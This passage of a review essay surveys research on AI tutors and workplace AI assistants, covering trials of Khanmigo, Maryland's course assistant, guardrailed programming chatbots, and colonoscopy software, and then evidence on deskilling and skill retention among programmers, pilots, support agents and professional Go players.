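Following students for months is better than testing them after 40 minutes. But much of what the suite records happens while the chatbot is helping, and good conversations don't reliably lead to better unassisted performance, as Blasco and Charisi found with their Socratic chatbot. In Lee and colleagues' data, the kinds of messages students sent and their earlier marks together explained less than half of the variation in exam scores. The suite's optional exam scores are therefore probably its most important part.

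They matter even more because OpenAI wants to use the suite to improve its models as well as study them. A model trained to score well with an automatic grader may do so in ways that teach nothing, as the simulated tutors did with their leading questions. OpenAI could guard against this by regularly checking whether students whose conversations score highly later do better without ChatGPT.

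## Getting people to use the help as intended

In Google's trial in Sierra Leone, schools set aside lesson time for the chatbot, and pupils could not switch it to giving answers. But most students can leave a tutor closed or find a way around it. Students who use it willingly may also give up another activity that would have taught them more.

### A tutor that pupils seldom asked

Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the online learning platform Khan Academy, gives hints and asks questions instead of stating answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested it over two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils who were behind in maths already had daily small-group sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades carried on as before, which in 14 of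 the schools included some other maths software.

The program raised maths scores by about 0.06 SD over a school year. There was no clear gain in the first year, but there was a gain of about 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised more. The program is good value for a school at roughly $15 per pupil per year.

However, Khan Academy might have produced the same gain without the AI. The Tennessee pupils gained about 0.007 SD per hour. In earlier research on the platform, an hour of ordinary practice raised scores by 0.005 SD on average, and by 0.009 SD in the classrooms that used the platform most efficiently.

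They also hardly used the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 pupils to their practice records from the second year. Almost all of them (96%) had tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which he or she made a mistake. Most of the messages contained little mathematics:

| What pupils sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
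| A number or short phrase in reply to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a ready-made request, such as one for help checking an answer | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a yes or no, or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The largest group is hard to interpret because a pupil who replies "48" may have thought carefully or guessed, and a tutor that asks questions invites short replies.

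Oreopoulos and Low found that pupils who mastered more skills each week improved more on the maths test. Among pupils who mastered the same number of skills, those who chatted more with Khanmigo did not improve more. Khanmigo could still have helped some pupils master those skills, but they had so few real conversations with it that it probably accounts for little of the gain.

### How Sal Khan reads the result

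Sal Khan, who founded and runs Khan Academy, argues in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that the program's real impact was 0.14 SD, a larger figure from the same trial. He describes this as the gain among pupils who stayed for the whole second year. The lower figures also include the roughly two in five pupils who caught up and left the sessions during the study.

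Oreopoulos and Low got 0.14 SD by dividing the second-year gain among all assigned pupils, 0.084 SD, by the share of terms those pupils spent in the sessions, about 0.6. They avoided comparing only the pupils who stayed because pupils left when they improved, so the comparison would have kept the program's slowest learners. Their calculation assumes that pupils kept no benefit after leaving, and if they did keep some, 0.14 is too high. In either case, the result measures the whole program and does not show that Khanmigo taught anyone.

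Khan accepts that pupils rarely used the tutor. He blames their reluctance to ask for help and a design that waited for them to ask. Khan Academy has since built Khanmigo into practice, so pupils no longer have to open it. In a small test of this idea during the trial, the chat window opened by itself from 29 January 2026, but pupils messaged Khanmigo no more often than before. The full redesign goes further, so it may work better. But even with the window open, pupils still have to think of something to type, and a pupil who can't see what is wrong with 3x + 2 = 21 may not know what to ask.

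### The five-percent problem

The pupils in Tennessee practised for about 30 minutes a week, but Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* describes a Stanford study in which children barely opened the program. Two school districts gave young children an AI reading tutor, meant to be used in two 30-minute sessions a week. The researchers randomly assigned children to work alone or with a human helper, either an after-school staff member or an older pupil who read well.

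| Setting | Weekly use, alone | Weekly use, with a helper |
|---|---|---|
| After school | About 2 minutes | About 3 minutes |
| In class | A little over 5 minutes | Almost 10 minutes |

Use of the AI tutor averaged five minutes a week, or about one session every five weeks, since children who used it in class spent nearly 26 minutes on it at a time. Many children did not log on at all in most weeks, and those who did were more likely to be doing well already. Reading scores were about the same with and without a helper, but neither group came close to the 30 minutes a week that the tutor's maker recommends, so the scores are weak evidence of whether it can teach reading.

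*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use educational software as directed. Education researchers call this the *five-percent problem*, after a 2024 article by Laurence Holt. Suppose those students gain 0.30 SD and the rest gain nothing. The company can truthfully advertise a gain of 0.30 SD for students who use the software as directed, but a school that buys it for everyone gets an average gain of 0.015 SD. Even the 0.30 may overstate the software's effect, because students who use it as directed tend to be keener and might have improved without it. Schools should therefore ask for the intention-to-treat effect, which includes the students who never logged on.

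### Switching off the guardrails

Students who do use a tutor may not want the kind of help it gives. In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave 885 students on an introductory programming course three short tasks and a chatbot that would explain ideas but not write code. Pressing a button marked "See Solution" removed this limit. Half the students pressed it at least once, and 14% pressed it on all three tasks.

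The button may have been unusually tempting. The instructors had told students they were welcome to use it, and the tasks counted for only 0.1% of the course grade. The guarded chatbot also didn't receive the problem unless the student described it, whereas the button sent the model the full problem, so some students may have pressed it to get better-informed help.

On the course's supervised exams, students who had used the button on one or two tasks averaged 72 or 73, about the same as those who had never used it. Those who had used it on all three averaged 66, though the button may not have caused the lower scores, because weaker students get stuck more often. The occasional users seem to have been selective, since only 17% of students pressed the button on the second task, compared with 38% or 39% on the other two. A student who occasionally looks at a solution is probably fine, but one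 who does so every time may need a teacher's attention.

Most students who used the button said they were stuck or wanted to check their work, while others mentioned curiosity, lack of time or laziness. One told the designers, "don't give us the option to be lazy". The records don't clearly support lack of time as a cause, since students who started on the last day were no more likely to press the button than those who started several days earlier.

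Older tutoring software had a similar problem with students who clicked through hints to get the answer, but those students had few other places to find it. If a guarded chatbot frustrates students today, they can paste the task into ChatGPT, where their teacher can't see what they ask. Kapoor and colleagues suggest letting students see a solution after they have been stuck for a long time. That would keep more of them using the tutor and give the teacher a record of who needed the answer.

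### Chatbots that only ask questions

A chatbot that never gives an answer requires even more patience from students. *When AI only asks* (Westbye, Eriksen and Blikstad-Balas, 2026) studied 17 Norwegian pupils aged 13 and 14 as they planned a description of their home town. For 45 minutes, the chatbot asked each pupil one question at a time and refused to write any of the text.

Some pupils resisted. Of the 201 replies, 45 were very short or did not address the question, often just "no" or "do not know". Two pupils asked the chatbot seven times to write for them, and one pupil swore at it. Others answered steadily throughout. One girl first said there was nothing special about her town. When the chatbot asked what she could see, hear or smell near the school, she described red wooden walls, yellow brick and bark that smelled stronger after rain, and then remembered a sledging hill.

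Questions about the senses and memories usually got pupils to add detail, while questions about what a place meant to them worked mainly after they had described something concrete. A designer could therefore reduce resistance by asking easier questions first. But the study covered one class, mostly in a single lesson, and analysed the conversations rather than the finished texts, so it doesn't show whether the questions improved anyone's writing or whether pupils would grow more or less willing to answer over a term.

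Older students have made similar complaints about programming tutors. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026) randomly assigned 132 programming students to one of four AI assistants, which differed in their teaching style and in how much information they had about the student's work. Students gave the lowest ratings to the one that taught through questions and had the full context. Getting only questions may have been more annoying when the assistant could evidently see the problem.

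Low ratings alone don't prove that a tutor teaches badly. The Harvard physics students also thought they had learned less from the lesson that taught them more, and people who used CoMeT found it frustrating even though it eventually gave way. Ratings still matter because students who dislike a tutor can stop using it. A tutor that teaches slightly less per hour but keeps its students could easily teach them more over a term.

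Teachers can help by explaining from the start why an AI agent holds answers back. *A Theory-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent Supporting Open-Ended STEM+C Learning* (2026) recommends this for a question-asking agent used in school science and computing. One student called the agent "broken", and another complained that when their group was lost, it had only asked questions. Teachers thought students had come to expect immediate answers from using ChatGPT. When students stopped trying to get answers from the agent, they often talked to each other and worked out a solution. This works for a group that knows enough to make progress, but a group that is truly lost still needs an explanation.

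### When the tutor replaces something better

Heavy use can also be a problem if the tutor replaces activities that were teaching students more. The University of Maryland developed an AI assistant for its 40,000 students and asked Jing Liu, an education researcher there, to test it before releasing it to everyone. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses. The trial covered 2,379 students in subjects from English to biology. The assistant answered students from materials their instructor chose.

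When Liu, Sweet and colleagues compared classes taking the same course, those with the assistant had final grades 0.37 SD lower. Across all the courses the loss was 0.29 SD, which was not significant at the usual 5% level. Students with the assistant also took part less on the course website:

| Activity on the course website | Change with the assistant |
|---|---|
| Pages viewed | −0.37 SD |
| Days active | −0.51 SD |
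| Discussions, assignments and quizzes | −0.90 SD |

Some of this decline is harmless, such as when a student asks the assistant for an exam date instead of opening the course page. But the largest drop was in activities that give students practice, such as quizzes, and the assistant did little to replace them. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work. Students who used the assistant were also more likely than their classmates to report asking the instructor fewer questions.

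The size of the loss is very uncertain, because the trial compared only 30 instructors, however many students they taught. Statistically significant effects in trials that small tend to be overestimates, since smaller estimates rarely reach significance. A few strict markers could also have produced part of the result for grades, and a few instructors who set fewer online activities, such as quizzes, could have produced part of the result for recorded participation.

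Instructors in the trial could set the assistant either to answer directly or to tutor, so the trial did not test withholding answers. In the trial across 19 universities, where exam scores rose, most instructors required students to make an attempt before getting the answer, so the AI added practice to the course. This could explain why the two results differ in direction, though the instructors and courses also differed in many other ways. Instructors who add an AI assistant should probably check whether students are still doing the quizzes.

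In the Maryland trial, students whose parents had not been to university lost more than twice as much as other students. The reason isn't clear. If the pattern is real, a tool the university meant to offer everyone would have widened an existing gap.

### Showing people how they have used AI

Guardrails and required attempts both restrict what a student can get from the chatbot. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to change what people asked for without restricting them. They wanted to reduce *answer offloading*, or asking the assistant for the complete answer instead of working it out.

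In an online experiment, 704 British adults practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. One group practised alone, and four groups had an assistant that gave guidance by default but stated the full answer if asked.

Two of these four groups received a short feedback message after each problem. It described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, then suggested something to notice about their understanding on the next problem. It did not tell them to ask for less help. For each correct answer, two groups earned 10 points if they had used no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. One group had both the feedback and the points.

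| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Feedback multiplied the odds of asking for a full answer by 0.47 and the odds of getting a test question right by 1.51. In the table, the second effect amounts to 5 or 6 points on the test. The points system had no significant effect on either outcome.

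The evidence for feedback is promising but not strong. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.22 to 1.00 for answer offloading and from 0.98 to 2.33 for the test, so feedback may have had almost no effect. Both results are significant only because Maier and colleagues predicted their direction in advance and tested for that direction alone. The test also came straight after practice, so it didn't measure whether the learning lasted. People who got feedback scored about the same as those who had never had AI, so feedback may protect learning without improving on ordinary practice.

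The feedback seems to have worked by making people less likely to ask for full answers on consecutive problems. People with feedback were about as likely as those with AI alone to ask for at least one full answer. But after asking for one, they asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without feedback.

The points seem to have discouraged people from using the assistant in general. People asked for help on fewer problems, although they could have asked for any amount of guidance and still earned full marks. They may have seen the scheme as a penalty for using AI at all. The points were also worth no money, so a reward that people cared about might have worked better.

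The assistant's default setting may have mattered as much as the feedback. Fewer than 40% of people with AI alone ever asked for a full answer, and the group's test scores were not significantly lower than those of people without AI. The harm was clearer in the fraction experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues, where most users mainly asked for answers. Having to ask explicitly for the answer is a small obstacle, but it may make some people try the problem first.

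This kind of feedback would suit a general-purpose chatbot, because users could still get every answer they want. After solving 3(x + 2) = 21 for a pupil, the chatbot could mention that it has now removed the brackets for her in four equations, and offer her another to try alone.

### Teaching students how to ask

Another approach is to train students before they start. *Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a four-week summer course on probability and statistics in Tehran. One group practised without AI, a second used a chatbot freely, and a third used the same chatbot after training. The training taught students to treat the model as a tutor that makes mistakes, to ask for reasoning and small hints before answers, and to check its output. The trained group also got weekly reminders.

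The training changed students' behavior only moderately. Three raters scored the chats against six rules for good use. Trained students followed 3.2 rules on average, and untrained students followed 2.4. They were better at asking how to solve a problem than at testing themselves or checking the model's claims.

On the last weekly quiz, which students took without AI, the trained group averaged 73, compared with 57 for the untrained group and 50 for those without AI. On a final exam two weeks later, the trained group averaged 70 and the other two groups averaged 56. Only 37 students remained in the analysis, so most of these gaps could be due to chance. A more basic problem is that, before comparing scores, Amanlou and colleagues moved two untrained students who had used the chatbot well into the trained group, and two trained students who had used it badly into the untrained group. The results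 therefore partly compare students with good and bad habits, who may have differed before the course began. The researchers had also balanced the original groups by hand instead of assigning students at random.

Training takes few enough resources to be worth a proper trial. It would also address a problem that feedback on past requests may not, since a student who knows she has been asking for too many answers may still not know what to ask for instead.

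### Practice that teachers assign and supervise

Schools can also include the tutor in lessons. Barshay describes Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor, which a school district in Arizona gave to 6,000 middle-school pupils. Teachers chose which problems to assign and to whom, and could add their own. Pupils could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher in English, Spanish and several other languages.

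About half the pupils solved at least two problems a week, far more than the five-percent rule would predict. These pupils scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who had used Goblins less or not at all. But use was not randomly assigned, and pupils who solved more problems may have been more motivated. Two problems a week is also a low threshold. Only 6% of pupils reached the half hour a week that makers of educational software often recommend, so by that standard Goblins had the five-percent problem too.

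Setting aside time for practice doesn't make pupils talk to the tutor. Pupils in the Tennessee schools practised in supervised daily sessions but didn't ask Khanmigo much. A school could also require pupils to use the tutor after each mistake. Oreopoulos and Low mention a one-lesson experiment in the same district that included this rule, but the gain from AI help on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

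Supervised practice can still produce large gains. Khan contrasts the Tennessee result with a gain of 0.45 SD from supervised sessions in India, found in a study by one of the same researchers. The Tennessee pupils were also supervised, so supervision can't explain the difference. Khan points out that the Tennessee pupils had started below grade level and that most of the schools in the comparison already used other maths software. Learning software also tends to produce larger gains where ordinary teaching is weak. A school that already has good practice sessions should therefore expect a gain closer to the one in Tennessee.

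## Helping professionals without eroding their skill

A school can set aside lessons for practice and test its pupils afterwards, but an accounts office has to close the month's books, and its clients pay the same whether or not the trainee understood the entries. Few employers test what staff can still do without their tools. Someone also has to pay for the hour a trainee spends on a problem that the system could have solved in seconds.

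Firms know a lot about their workers' output and little about their skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the stock-formation gap. Company records of AI use mostly show people using skills they already have, and controlled experiments can detect new skills forming, but only on a small scale. A firm might not notice if AI were eroding its workers' skill, though the gap doesn't prove that this is happening.

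In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software engineers said that with AI they read documentation less and learned fewer new programming languages, or learned them less thoroughly. Skipping some of that reading and learning may be sensible, and people are often wrong about how much they have learned.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and half had a chatbot that could produce the full solution. The researchers paid everyone a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as possible, which resembles a working day more than a lesson. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

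The programmers who used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those who didn't, a gap of about 15 percentage points, or 0.74 SD. (Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly wider gap.) They were not significantly faster, although four people without AI ran out of time on the second program and everyone with AI finished. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which was probably good practice. Programmers would also need to be able to find errors to check AI-written code.

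Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the chatbot.

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and pasted that in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
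| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI, while the twelve in the first three rows averaged about 33%. Asking only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than pasting in finished code. The extra time seems worthwhile, but the groups are tiny, better programmers may ask better questions, and the quiz came straight after the task. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with coding agents, which need fewer instructions and so give people less reason to think about the problem.

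### Endoscopists before and after AI

Those programmers were learning something new. The best-known evidence that experts can lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and ran it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

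The clinics also got much busier at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from the waiting list, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Hurried doctors may have searched less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but not for workload.

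On days with the software, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it arrived. If the only change had been that they came to rely on the software, they should have done at least as well with it as they had before. The difference could be due to chance, but it also fits a change in the patients or the workload. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered from using it.

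A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
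| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI clearly helped only the less experienced doctors. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range excludes a loss as large as the one estimated in the Polish study, although the two studies counted different kinds of growths.

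Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. A doctor who will have the software again tomorrow might search less carefully today without having lost any skill. That would be easier to reverse than deskilling, but just as bad for the patients examined that day. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in unaided detection over three years at one hospital, and improvement among doctors who were already good at finding adenomas. The study team included developers of the software. So there is some evidence that AI makes experienced doctors less effective on days without it, but little evidence that the harm lasts.

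### Support agents during outages

Customer-support workers seem to have kept part of what they gained from AI. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies they could send, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained the most. The best agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

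Those figures measure assisted performance. The evidence about skill comes from outages, when the assistant stopped working for a few minutes to a few hours. Agents who had been using it still finished chats about 15% to 25% faster than before they had it. The advantage was small if the outage came a month after they started and larger after three months, which is consistent with learning.

NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* concludes that the AI assistant helped customer service agents learn and retain answers. That is plausible, but the assistant's outages were rare and the estimates are rough. Taken literally, the estimates imply that agents saved more time when the assistant was off than when it was on (10% to 15%), so the chats during outages may have been easier. The outage data also cover only chat length, and a shorter chat may not have solved the customer's problem.

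The agents who stayed faster during outages were those who had followed the suggestions most closely, but the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study who only pasted in the AI's code did badly on the quiz. One likely reason is that the agents' assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations, so each suggestion showed how an expert would answer that customer. Agents also saw the customer's reaction at once, while a programmer who pastes in a solution learns only that it runs. The agents would also soon face a similar question, since 16 topics made up over 90% of chats.

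*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result for writing. People who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool that showed them good examples later wrote better letters without the tool than people who had received feedback from human editors.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

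An assistant at work can't hold back answers for long, because the work has to get done. Designers have instead tried to change what people do before they accept an answer.

One method is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. A doctor might mark a scan before the software shows its marks. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means interrupting people so that they can't accept a suggestion without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested cognitive forcing with 199 people who were choosing ingredients to make meals healthier. Some had to choose first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but people rated the most effective designs worst. Kadir's workplace training software saves and locks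 the learner's first answer before the AI coach can respond.

People can accept fewer of an AI's mistakes without gaining skill. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Gajos and Lena Mamykina measured learning in three experiments on similar food choices. People who saw both a recommendation and an explanation made better choices but did not learn, whether they saw them before choosing or after making an initial choice. People learned only in the third experiment, where the AI gave an explanation without a recommendation, so they had to use the explanation to decide.

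In the accounts office, the software could point out that the contract behind a payment requires repayment, and leave the trainee to conclude that the payment is a loan. This approach would be too slow for hundreds of payments, and it would not help a trainee who doesn't know what makes something a loan.

Committing first may still build skill when the first attempt takes effort. Kewenig and colleagues cite a study in which students had to come up with ideas before consulting a language model. These students did no better at first, but gained the most on a later task without AI. Picking an ingredient takes a few seconds, which is perhaps too little effort to teach anything.

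Another design keeps the recommendation but changes the explanation. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), a system predicted what a person would probably choose and explained why its own choice differed. With an ordinary explanation, the trainee would read that the payment is a loan because the contract requires repayment. A contrastive explanation would add that the trainee may have taken it for a sale because it came from a regular customer, but that the sender's identity doesn't determine the type of payment.

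In an experiment with 628 people, contrastive explanations improved people's independent decisions more than ordinary explanations did, and people's decisions with the AI were no less accurate. This design suits busy workplaces because people still get the answer immediately. It depends on the AI correctly predicting the person's mistake, which is easier for common mistakes than for unusual ones.

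Software can also ask people to plan before they delegate. Kewenig and colleagues at Microsoft had 297 people write two business briefs with AI. For the first brief, half had to specify the reader, the message and the aim, and then divide up the task, before the AI wrote a draft. Their briefs were 0.29 SD better than the other half's. On the second brief, without the planning prompts, they were still 0.21 SD ahead and gave the AI clearer instructions.

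Everyone had AI for both briefs, so the experiment shows that people learned to direct an AI, at least for the next few minutes, but not that they could write a better brief alone. The first brief took 27.8 minutes with planning and 16.4 without it, and people who planned rated the AI as less helpful. Even with a bonus for the best briefs, more than a third of each group pasted the task's wording into the chatbot for the second brief. Feedback on people's own AI use, which reduced requests for full answers in the British fraction experiment, might discourage this copying.

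The most direct option is to schedule some work without AI, but this is difficult to enforce. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

### What airlines know about unaided practice

Airlines have dealt with the erosion of professional skill for decades. Autopilots control most of a typical flight, so pilots may fly by hand for only a few minutes around take-off and landing.

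In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

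A larger study did find a loss of manual skill. In *Flying the Needles*, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots did. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Pilots don't join long-haul fleets at random, but the comparison is good evidence that even very experienced people need to keep practising.

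The two studies are compatible, since a pilot can fly acceptably and still be less precise than a colleague who practises more. The finding about thinking is probably more relevant to office work. A bookkeeper who has relied on AI for three years will remember how to enter a payment, but may have trouble deciding which account to check first when the totals don't match. Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled studies of skills that people had stopped using, and also found that cognitive skills faded more than physical ones.

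Regulators now require some of this practice. Under American and European rules, a pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers. Since 2019 American airlines have also had to train pilots in simulators to fly departures and arrivals by hand, and to cope with stalls and unreliable speed readings. In 2022 the Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights too, but it set no minimum.

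Other professions could copy the simulator. An accounts office could keep an old month's records with known errors and have the bookkeeper reconcile them by hand twice a year. That would provide both practice and the unassisted test that most workplaces lack. Clinics could do the same with recorded colonoscopies.

### When slower help repays its cost

Suppose an analyst writes two reports a week with AI. Skill-building help adds 11 minutes to each of the first 20 reports, about as much as the planning prompts added to the first brief in the Microsoft experiment. The training therefore costs 220 minutes. Afterwards the analyst works at normal speed but catches half of the AI's serious mistakes, while an untrained colleague catches none. The average saving is:

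saving per report = chance of a serious mistake × share caught × cost of the mistake

If the AI makes a serious mistake in one report in 50, and each mistake takes five hours (300 minutes) to fix later, the training saves an average of 1/50 × 1/2 × 300 = 3 minutes per report. It makes up for the 220 minutes it took after 220 / 3, or about 73, reports.

| Serious mistakes | Cost of each | Saving per report | Reports needed | Time at two a week |
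|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 5 hours | 3 minutes | 73 | 37 weeks |
| 1 in 500 | 5 hours | 0.3 minutes | 733 | 7 years |
| 1 in 500 | 50 hours | 3 minutes | 73 | 37 weeks |

As AI gets more reliable, the training is worth paying for only if the remaining mistakes are serious. It would make more sense for a doctor who might miss a cancer than for someone who writes internal newsletters. The result also depends heavily on the share of mistakes that training helps people catch, which is a guess because none of these experiments measured it. If the analyst caught one in ten instead of half, the training in the first row would take three and a half years to pay for itself.

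Many employees would have left by then and taken the skill with them, which is one reason economists who model apprenticeship expect firms to provide too little of it.

### Trainees whose first tasks disappear

Trainees face a further difficulty because firms often automate the simplest tasks first. Earlier trainees matched hundreds of payments to invoices and gradually learned what a normal month looks like. If the system does the matching, today's trainee starts with the hardest payments, the ones the system couldn't match.

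Beginners also ask their colleagues less. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with junior software developers. In 12 of 13 interviews, the developers had stopped asking senior colleagues how to write something or which package to use, because AI answered those questions. They still asked about business rules and the overall design of the software. That may be a better use of a senior's time, but the simple questions also showed the senior what a junior didn't understand. Most of the developers thought they were learning less deeply than they would have by reading and by trial and error.

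Matthew Beane (2019) studied a similar change in surgery. For *Shadow Learning*, he spent two years observing traditional and robotic operations at five sites and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In traditional surgery, the surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so the trainee takes part from the beginning and gradually does more. With a surgical robot, the surgeon can control all the instruments from a console and do almost everything alone, so trainees mostly watched. Trainees had been learning by helping the surgeon, and the robot removed the need for that help without automating the easy steps.

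A minority of trainees became competent anyway. They concentrated on robotic surgery early, which weakened their general training, and they rehearsed on simulators and with videos of operations. They also operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision, although the rules required more. Beane named this *shadow learning* because it was out of sight and often went against hospital policy. Hospitals can hardly plan to train surgeons this way, since most trainees did not manage it and patients bore some of the risk.

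An employer can instead reserve some real work for trainees. The accounts office could give its trainee one payment in ten to classify before the system shows its answer, and have the bookkeeper review the cases where the trainee and the system disagree. The trainee would see ordinary payments as well as difficult ones, and the bookkeeper would get some practice too.

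## Learning from systems that surpass every human

The bookkeeper can correct the trainee because the bookkeeper knows the job. The tutor in the block-building study knew how to build the pyramid, so she could choose hints that led a child towards it. Scaffolding normally needs a teacher who knows both the skill and the steps to learning it. But in Go and chess, programs have become far stronger than any person, so no human can teach a champion everything these programs can do. The programs can show good moves, but they don't explain why a move is good or what the champion missed.

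Researchers can test whether champions learn from systems that surpass every human. Professionals play tournament games without help from a program, so the quality of their moves measures their unassisted performance.

### What professional Go players learned

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world Go champion Lee Sedol. Players could get strong programs of their own from 2017. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured how professional play changed. They took the first 60 moves of games from 1950 to 2021, more than 5.8 million moves in all, and used KataGo, another superhuman program, to score each one:

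quality = 100 − (% chance of winning after KataGo's best move − % chance of winning after the player's move)

If KataGo's move would give a player a 55% chance of winning and the player's own move gives a 52% chance, the player's move has a quality of 97. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that departed from every earlier game in their records. After 2016, players made these new moves earlier in the game, and the moves were better. The table compares average quality with that of other moves played before superhuman AI, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game.

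| Type of move | Before superhuman AI | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

Trying something new used to cost a player about 0.6 points, and afterwards it cost about 0.1.

These figures don't show how much of the gain came from invention and how much from copying. A player may have learned a new move from a program at home, and only one move per game counts as new, although every position after it is new too. Shin and colleagues therefore ran several tests for copying. About 40% of all moves matched KataGo's choice, but quality also rose among the other 60%. It rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21, and for replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. Memorised moves therefore can't explain the whole improvement, though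 players who missed KataGo's first choice may still have been copying its second. Professionals certainly did some copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often they choose the same move as a program.

*Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, cites research on a natural experiment in Go. Korean Army players who had no access to the new Go programs did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This makes it less likely that something other than the programs improved Go play.

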